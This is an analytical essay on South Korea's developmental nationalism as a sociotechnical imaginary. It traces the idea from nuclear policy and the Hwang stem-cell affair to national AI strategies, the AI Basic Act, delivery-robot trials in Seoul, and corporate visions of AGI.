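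The constitution of 1987 shows the same continuity. Article 127 says that the state "shall strive to develop the national economy" by promoting innovation in science and technology and cultivating information and human resources. As in Park's constitution of 1972, science appears as a means to economic growth. The United States constitution mentions science only where it lets Congress reward inventors with patents. The Korean clause may have survived out of inertia, so its survival doesn't show how much anyone cared about it. But the drafters were replacing a dictatorship's constitution, and they apparently didn't consider this part dictatorial.

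Reform usually dealt with how the state pursued its projects. South Korea set up an independent nuclear regulator in 2011 and strengthened ethical review after the Hwang affair. Both were improvements, and the regulator was decades overdue, but they also let officials answer critics without reconsidering the goal. Jasanoff and colleagues write that the country came to take technological risks more seriously while still weighing them against the bigger threat of falling behind.

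A simpler explanation for the weakness of the anti-nuclear movement is that officials didn't have to listen to it. In *Protesting Policy and Practice in South Korea's Nuclear Energy Industry*, Richardson points to energy policymaking that was closed to outsiders to explain why activists could not stop the government from expanding nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. This explanation is compatible with Kim's, but the two lead to different expectations. If access was the obstacle, policy should change once a sympathetic government takes office. On Kim's account, even that government should find it hard to give up reactors, because officials and voters regard them as a measure of national progress.

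### Bionationalism as an alternative

Gottweis and Byoungsoo Kim explain the Hwang affair differently. Korean nationalism had long defined the nation by shared blood. They argue that a new "bionationalism" was replacing blood with scientific markers such as genes, egg cells and stem cells. Under bionationalism, the nation is a population that biomedicine should improve and the state should defend against biological threats from abroad.

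This explains the egg donors better than an argument about industrial competitiveness does. From 1961 the government had run a birth control campaign with regional quotas, and officials forced some women to be sterilised to meet them. The campaign set a precedent for treating women's reproduction as a national resource, and the 2005 pledges to donate eggs fit that precedent uncomfortably well.

The strongest evidence against the view that South Koreans put growth before every other national purpose is the beef protests of 2008. In April, the government agreed to lift a ban on American beef, imposed because of "mad cow" disease. The agreement was part of opening up trade, which an export economy is supposed to want. But protests grew until perhaps a million people across the country joined candlelight demonstrations on 10 June. News media repeated claims by scientists that Koreans were genetically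 more susceptible to the human form of the disease.

The protests also show that nationalism about science could come from below. Membership of the online forum "I Love Hwang Woo-Suk" rose from 10,000 to 110,000 after the *PD Notebook* broadcast, and rallies continued after the state abandoned Hwang. Gottweis and Byoungsoo Kim are not quite consistent about this. They call the mobilisation of egg donors mainly a product of grassroots networks, but elsewhere they say mobilisation in the Hwang case largely operated from the top down.

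Still, Sang-Hyun Kim's explanation covers more of the evidence. Bionationalism does not explain the case of nuclear reactors, where the same language of catching up and technological independence had been in use since the 1960s. Even in Hwang's case, the economic motive remains, since Gottweis and Byoungsoo Kim include the nation's "economic future" in their account of bionationalism. In *Explaining Hwang-Gate* (2010), they write that the state backed Hwang in the hope of establishing Korean leadership in biotechnology, which is developmental nationalism, though they use a different name. They add an explanation of why the feeling was so strong and why ordinary people acted on it without being asked.

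### The nuclear phase-out and its reversal

A government sympathetic to the anti-nuclear movement took office in May 2017. The following month, Moon Jae-in spoke at the closing of Kori-1, South Korea's first commercial reactor, and promised to cancel planned reactors and stop extending the lives of old ones. He said the existing policy dated from when South Korea was a developing country and had put cheap electricity ahead of people's safety. The movement had been making a similar argument for years.

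Two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were nearly 30 per cent complete when Moon suspended the work for three months and let a citizens' panel decide whether to finish them. Organisers selected participants to reflect the population, gave them materials from both sides, and brought 471 of them together for a final three-day session in October. They voted by 59.5 to 40.5 per cent to finish the reactors, but 53.2 per cent wanted the country to reduce its reliance on nuclear power in general. The government accepted both results.

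This was a remarkable change in who got to speak from 1969, when officials planned the programme among themselves. A majority also favoured less nuclear power in future, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public sees reactors as proof of national progress. But the government planned a very slow phase-out, with more reactors running in 2022 than in 2017 and the last not closing for about sixty years.

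Moon also kept promoting Korean reactors abroad, including to the Czech Republic, while cancelling new ones at home, and he proposed to turn the dismantling of old plants into a new industry. This is the best evidence for Kim's thesis from the period, because even a president who considered nuclear power too dangerous for a crowded country treated the technology as something South Korea should be good at and earn money from.

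Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, won the presidency in 2022 on a promise to end the phase-out. His government revived two cancelled reactors, Shin-Hanul 3 and 4, and set a target of exporting ten reactors by 2030. In 2025 a Korean company signed a contract for two reactors in the Czech Republic, which Moon had courted as a customer. Lee Jae-myung, from Moon's party, became president that June and did not restore the phase-out. In January 2026, after public debates and opinion polls, his government confirmed it would build two more large reactors planned under Yoon.

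South Korea's return to nuclear power does not by itself show that the imaginary reasserted itself. Sweden and Belgium also abandoned their plans to do without nuclear power at around the same time, and neither has South Korea's history of developmental nationalism. Expensive gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the need to cut carbon emissions probably explain much of the Korean reversal too. Kim's claim also risks becoming impossible to refute. If both a phase-out and a return to building count as signs of the same imaginary, the imaginary can't explain why the government chose one or the other. The claim is more convincing as one about how politicians justify their choices, since governments on both sides promised a nuclear industry that would compete abroad.

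The state left spent fuel out of the Kyŏngju bargain, and the fuel still has no permanent disposal site. According to *Consolidating the Strata* (2025), South Korea has the world's highest density of nuclear power plants, and local residents continue to refuse disposal facilities.

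## What does the concept show about national AI strategies?

Sang-Hyun Kim appears to have published nothing on AI. The Harvard STS Program lists Kim's interests as the history and cultural politics of science and technology in twentieth-century Korea, the politics of expertise, and critical development studies. Other scholars have applied the concept to AI, including Jongheon Kim in the case of South Korea. Jongheon Kim writes of "technological developmentalism", the imaginary of technology as a means of national economic growth. Eun-Sung Kim had already used the term in a study of Korean policy on other technologies. Technological developmentalism is narrower than developmental nationalism because it covers what technology is for but not how Koreans imagine the nation.

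### Borrowing a policy and changing its purpose

Korean science policy reports usually devote a chapter to what other countries are doing. In *Policy Glocalization in the Korean Research Governance of Converging Technology*, Eun-Sung Kim follows one idea that reached Korea through such reports, "technological convergence", which means merging fields such as nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology. Eun-Sung Kim compared American, European and Korean policy reports and interviewed seventeen people, mostly experts at government institutes.

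An American report in 2003 proposed using technological convergence to enhance human abilities, while a European report in 2004 proposed using it to serve sustainable development and democracy. South Korea's first guidelines, in 2007, stayed close to the American definition. The 2008 plan added a type of convergence peculiar to Korea, which combined new technologies with established industries to create a "new growth engine". It also brought in the humanities and social sciences, to help develop products rather than to study technology's effects on society. Officials explained that if Koreans could foresee how society would change, they could make promising products like the iPad.

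The idea of sustainable development changed similarly when it became "green growth" in 2008. The first draft of the green growth law classified nuclear power as a green technology, and the final text omitted the draft's provisions on social equality.

Eun-Sung Kim's own evidence suggests that South Korea's difference from the United States and Europe later shrank. By 2013 the American vision of convergence included new industries and the European one included competitiveness, while South Korea's 2014 policy added solutions to social problems. Some of the Korean changes also had bureaucratic causes. Korean convergence policy began to include the humanities just after the government merged the ministries of science and education, along with the foundations that funded their research.

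### AI-essentialism in South Korea and France

Jongheon Kim (2023), in *Traveling AI-essentialism and national AI strategies*, compares the South Korean and French strategies with each other and with each country's earlier visions of information technology. The two strategies share what Jongheon Kim calls AI-essentialism, an international discourse that formed over about a decade. It presents AI development as natural, which helps political and industrial leaders justify investing more in it. The term draws on "future essentialism", the habit of describing a future as already fixed, so that a country can only prepare for it.

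South Korea and France had different older imaginaries because their experiences differed. In South Korea, state promotion of IT had coincided with great export success, which supported technological developmentalism. The French imaginary was "the American challenge", a phrase that recalls Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber's 1967 bestseller about American companies overtaking Europe's. France had founded a national computer maker to resist the American companies, but ten years later the company merged with a subsidiary of one.

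According to Jongheon Kim, each strategy combined AI-essentialism with the older imaginary, so the measures differed. The stated aims fit this account. South Korea's strategy included a figure for the expected economic gain from AI. The French strategy, presented as "AI for Humanity", favoured fields such as early detection of disease, care for areas short of doctors, and emission-free city transport. It also aimed to strengthen a French and European AI industry.

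Two countries are too few to show that the imaginaries caused the difference. South Korea also had large electronics manufacturers with no equal in France, so a Korean government with no particular vision might still have focused on industry. The two visions also don't prevent cooperation. Digital Watch's *South Korea-France partnership reshapes AI and technology cooperation strategy* describes agreements on AI and semiconductors that Presidents Lee Jae-myung and Emmanuel Macron endorsed in 2026.

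Jongheon Kim's other work examines the hopes and fears behind the Korean version. *Promoting the ICT Industry for the future with fears from the past* (2021) studies policy documents and media coverage of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a slogan for the changes that AI and related technologies would bring. Political and business elites used the slogan to justify deregulation, appealing to both the hope of becoming a fully developed country and the fear of being colonised again. A conference paper, *We are So Late as Always, but Not That Much*, sums up this hope and fear as "we can do it" and "we are so late". It also proposes that progressive governments have used such nationalist appeals more actively than conservative ones, which fits Sang-Hyun Kim's observation that much of the Korean left shared developmental nationalism.

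Korea shares the fear of being late with the Belgian region of Wallonia, which adopted its own AI strategy in 2019. Flore also analyses that strategy as a sociotechnical imaginary in *“A Train We Can't Miss” for Economic Recovery*. But the fear draws on different memories, of colonial rule in Korea and of the decline of heavy industry in Wallonia.

### How a prediction becomes a commitment

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) studied fourteen documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They found the same argument in all four countries, which is that AI is coming whatever anyone does, either as a break with history or as the next in a line of technological revolutions. According to this argument, the country must pursue AI because its rivals are doing so, and national leaders must take charge because nobody knows quite how it will turn out.

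As Bareis and Katzenbach point out, the end of this argument is hard to reconcile with the beginning. If nothing can stop or redirect AI, leaders have little to decide. But the inconsistency is politically useful, because a government can avoid the question of whether to pursue AI and still take credit for how the country pursues it.

The national strategies described different futures. Germany tied AI to manufacturing and constitutional values, and France to a humanist mission. The Trump administration promised to free American industry from barriers, while China's plan included monitoring "group cognition and psychological changes" to keep society stable.

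Strategies then help to bring about the AI they describe. Governments attach money, rules and institutions to the vision, companies and researchers adjust to them, and an option becomes a promise that politicians would be embarrassed to break. Bareis and Katzenbach call the possible result "lock-in". This is plausible, but they studied the texts and did not trace the effects of the spending. They also acknowledge that implementation meets resistance and unforeseen obstacles, and that American policy changed substantially after the 2016 election, which suggests that a strategy can be reversed fairly easily.

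The fear of falling behind set Korean nuclear policy apart from American policy in the 1970s, a contrast central to the nuclear case. On AI, both governments express this fear. The US Department of Defense, for example, warned that failure to adopt AI would weaken alliances and reduce prosperity.

### Korean AI policy from 2019 to 2026

Moon Jae-in's government published South Korea's first national AI strategy in 2019. The OECD's *National Strategy for AI* (2025), an entry submitted by the country's official contact, lists three objectives. South Korea was to rank third in the world in digital competitiveness by 2030, gain 455 trillion won through AI, and enter the top ten countries for quality of life. Even the quality-of-life objective is an international ranking. The entry marks the strategy as complete in 2022, eight years before the deadline for third place, and mentions an evaluation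 whose results are not public.

Under Moon the state also began building a "Data Dam", a public store of data for training AI, and offered companies high-performance computing. Yoon Suk Yeol replaced Moon's committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution with one on "digital platform government" but kept AI as a national priority.

Lee Jae-myung took office in 2025 with the goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy*, written by Chang at the Korea Labor Institute, describes the programme. Lee chose the head of LG's AI research institute as science minister and an AI executive from the internet company Naver as a senior presidential secretary. A National AI Strategy Committee under the president began work in September 2025. The 2026 budget proposal allocated 10.1 trillion won to AI. The government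 plans to invest about 530 billion won by 2027 in domestic foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other applications run on. It also plans a fund of more than 100 trillion won over five years for strategic industries, and 500 "AI factories" by 2030.

South Korea has a practical reason to build its own models. KEI's *The Sovereign AI Debate and Prospects of “Korean” AI* notes that American models have often failed on questions that require a close understanding of Korea, though it also warns of techno-nationalism and protectionism. The government is working with domestic industry towards national independence in AI, but, as with reactors, independence leaves room for foreign companies. OpenAI has ordered chips from Samsung and SK Hynix, which are planning data centres for it in South Korea, according to IVA's *Global Outlook*.

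Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Its full title pairs developing AI with establishing trust. Jongheon Kim (2024) argues that Korean debates on AI legislation presented promotion and regulation as a binary choice and often put competitiveness ahead of possible harm to society. Still, South Korea was among the first countries to pass a general law on AI. A government interested only in growth had little reason to do this unless it expected trust to help sales. In June 2026, an opinion article in Herald Business reported that South Korea had lost its top-tier place in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's index, which assesses countries by democratic values and fundamental rights, while Japan had kept its place.

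### The foundation-model programme under the nuclear headings

Jasanoff and Kim's six headings for comparing nuclear policy also fit the foundation-model programme. The right-hand column below is an illustration, not a published finding.

| | Reactors under Park and Chun | Domestic foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Failing to develop | Falling further behind the United States and China |
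| Policy focus | Learning to build reactors | Learning to build models |
| Stakes | Growth and independence | Growth, independence and jobs |
| Controversies | Little open dispute | Open dispute over jobs, protectionism and regulation |
| Closures | Government decisions | Decisions by an elected president and parliament |
| Civic epistemology | State scientists and foreign authorities | Company experts and international rankings |

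The match is closest in the first two rows. Chang begins with the gap in 2024, when the United States produced forty "notable" AI models, China fifteen and South Korea one. American private investment was about eighty times South Korea's. A gap this large is enough to make a government worry about falling behind, even without an inherited imaginary.

Democracy explains much of the difference at the lower levels. Chang warns that companies expecting better AI are already hiring fewer young people, and calls this an urgent problem whatever benefits AI brings later. Few Koreans could have publicly criticised the nuclear programme in a comparable way in 1975.

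A weakness of the exercise is that Jasanoff and Kim designed the headings to contrast two countries, and a French column would probably look much the same in the first two rows.

### Delivery robots in Seoul

In *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) examined what happens when part of the official vision is put into practice on city streets. Over two weeks, they spent more than 120 hours in two Seoul districts where the state supports trials of delivery robots. They walked beside the robots and interviewed operators, staff at fifteen businesses, and more than thirty people who shared the streets with the robots, such as couriers and sanitation workers. The robots in one district ran under a "regulatory sandbox", which exempts a trial from some ordinary rules.

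The robots were less autonomous than they looked. Human operators in casual clothes and face masks followed them with controllers, and hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". Café workers had to carry orders outside, load them into the robots and watch a separate app that beeped until they responded. Pedestrians routinely gave way to the robots, which Cheon and Shin call "robot privilege". Passers-by tended to find the robots cute, while people who saw them every day found them admirable.

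Jasanoff's 2015 definition requires an imaginary to be "publicly performed", and this was literally a public performance. But Cheon and Shin took the idea of a Korean national imaginary from earlier scholarship, and their fieldwork did not test it. A company elsewhere might hide its operators for purely commercial reasons. The admiration is evidence about the public, but people can admire a hardworking robot without sharing the state's plans for it.

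### Other explanations

*From Developmental State to Platform State* argues that the Korean state now resembles the operator of a digital platform, supplying data, computing and standards that private companies use to innovate. Tools such as the sandbox come from market-minded policy rather than the old developmental state. The paper describes the change in the government's methods well, but its account is not a direct alternative to the concept of an imaginary, because a state can stop directing companies and still aim for the same future.

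Bureaucratic habit is a closer competing explanation, since ministries can keep repeating a familiar procedure long after officials stop believing in the vision behind it. In *The path-dependent nature of smart city policies in South Korea*, Sonn, Song and colleagues find that officials planning "smart cities" stayed closer to Korea's traditional industrial policy than to foreign ideas of what a smart city is.

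The most serious alternative explanation is economic rivalry. Thurbon and Weiss, in *Economic statecraft at the frontier*, study intelligent robotics. The government named the field one of nine "new growth engines" in 2003, and four successive administrations promoted it. They attribute this persistence to geo-economic statecraft, in which a state builds up technology at home to fend off, outflank or keep pace with economic rivals. The chaebol, South Korea's big family-controlled conglomerates, were reluctant to take part at first, so the government worked with other firms. The chaebol became more willing as competition intensified.

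A national imaginary does not explain this change well, because the vision of a strong, self-reliant Korea was there throughout, and the companies changed course when their commercial position changed. The concept better explains why governments of both parties treated robots as something the nation had to master. Even there the two accounts overlap. Thurbon has also written about a "developmental mindset" among policymakers, and officials need some idea of the nation's place in the world before they can see a foreign company's success as a threat.

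Diplomacy also shapes South Korea's AI strategy. The government courts American AI companies while paying for domestic alternatives to them, and hedging explains this better than a belief in self-reliance does. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states" that gain freedom to act by delaying, hedging and aligning selectively. CSIS's *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* presents South Korea as a country that can connect American innovation with manufacturing.

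### Ambitions, results and belief

Strategy documents are good evidence of what a government wants others to think it will do. Tran (2026) observes in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works related to AI sovereignty, that an announcement establishes a mandate, but showing that a policy operates requires evaluating its implementation. Without the evaluation of South Korea's 2019 strategy, outsiders cannot easily tell how much the strategy achieved.

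AI adoption statistics are a poor substitute. South Korea ranked first in the OECD, with 28 per cent of companies using AI, but Chang cautions that the survey behind this figure included employees' personal use. A stricter survey of firms with at least fifty employees put the figure at 6 per cent in 2023.

Whether the public shares the vision is even harder to learn. Chang cites a Bank of Korea study which found that 51.8 per cent of Korean workers had used generative AI for work, about twice the American rate, but another comparison found that 33 per cent of people in each country had used it. The Korea Times (2025) reported that South Korea led the world in the growth of ChatGPT's smartphone users. That growth shows enthusiasm for a useful American product rather than for a national AI industry.

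Officials' use of the language of national development also doesn't prove that they believe in it. OpenAI's *South Korea Economic Blueprint* (2025) describes AI as Korea's "next growth engine", close to the phrase Korean ministries have used for two decades. A Korean agency could adopt such language to win a budget, just as a foreign company could adopt it to win business. Research on AI's place in Korean society is at an early stage, and Harvard's Korea Institute has completed only the first year of a multi-year project on the culture, politics and social effects of AI.

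### Companies' visions of AGI

Some writers apply the concept to actors other than states. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares 2024 essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Both men say they are not prophets but still make prophecies, present AGI as the next step in history, place its risks within an optimistic story, and imply that their companies are indispensable. Barkett argues that such visions can determine who has authority over a technology, much as a state's can, though the companies do not answer to voters.

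*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) extends the idea to rival camps in the debate over AI risk, using one text for each. Barkett acknowledges that close reading cannot show whether audiences accept a vision. This is a serious gap under Jasanoff's definition, because the vision in a chief executive's essay becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it.
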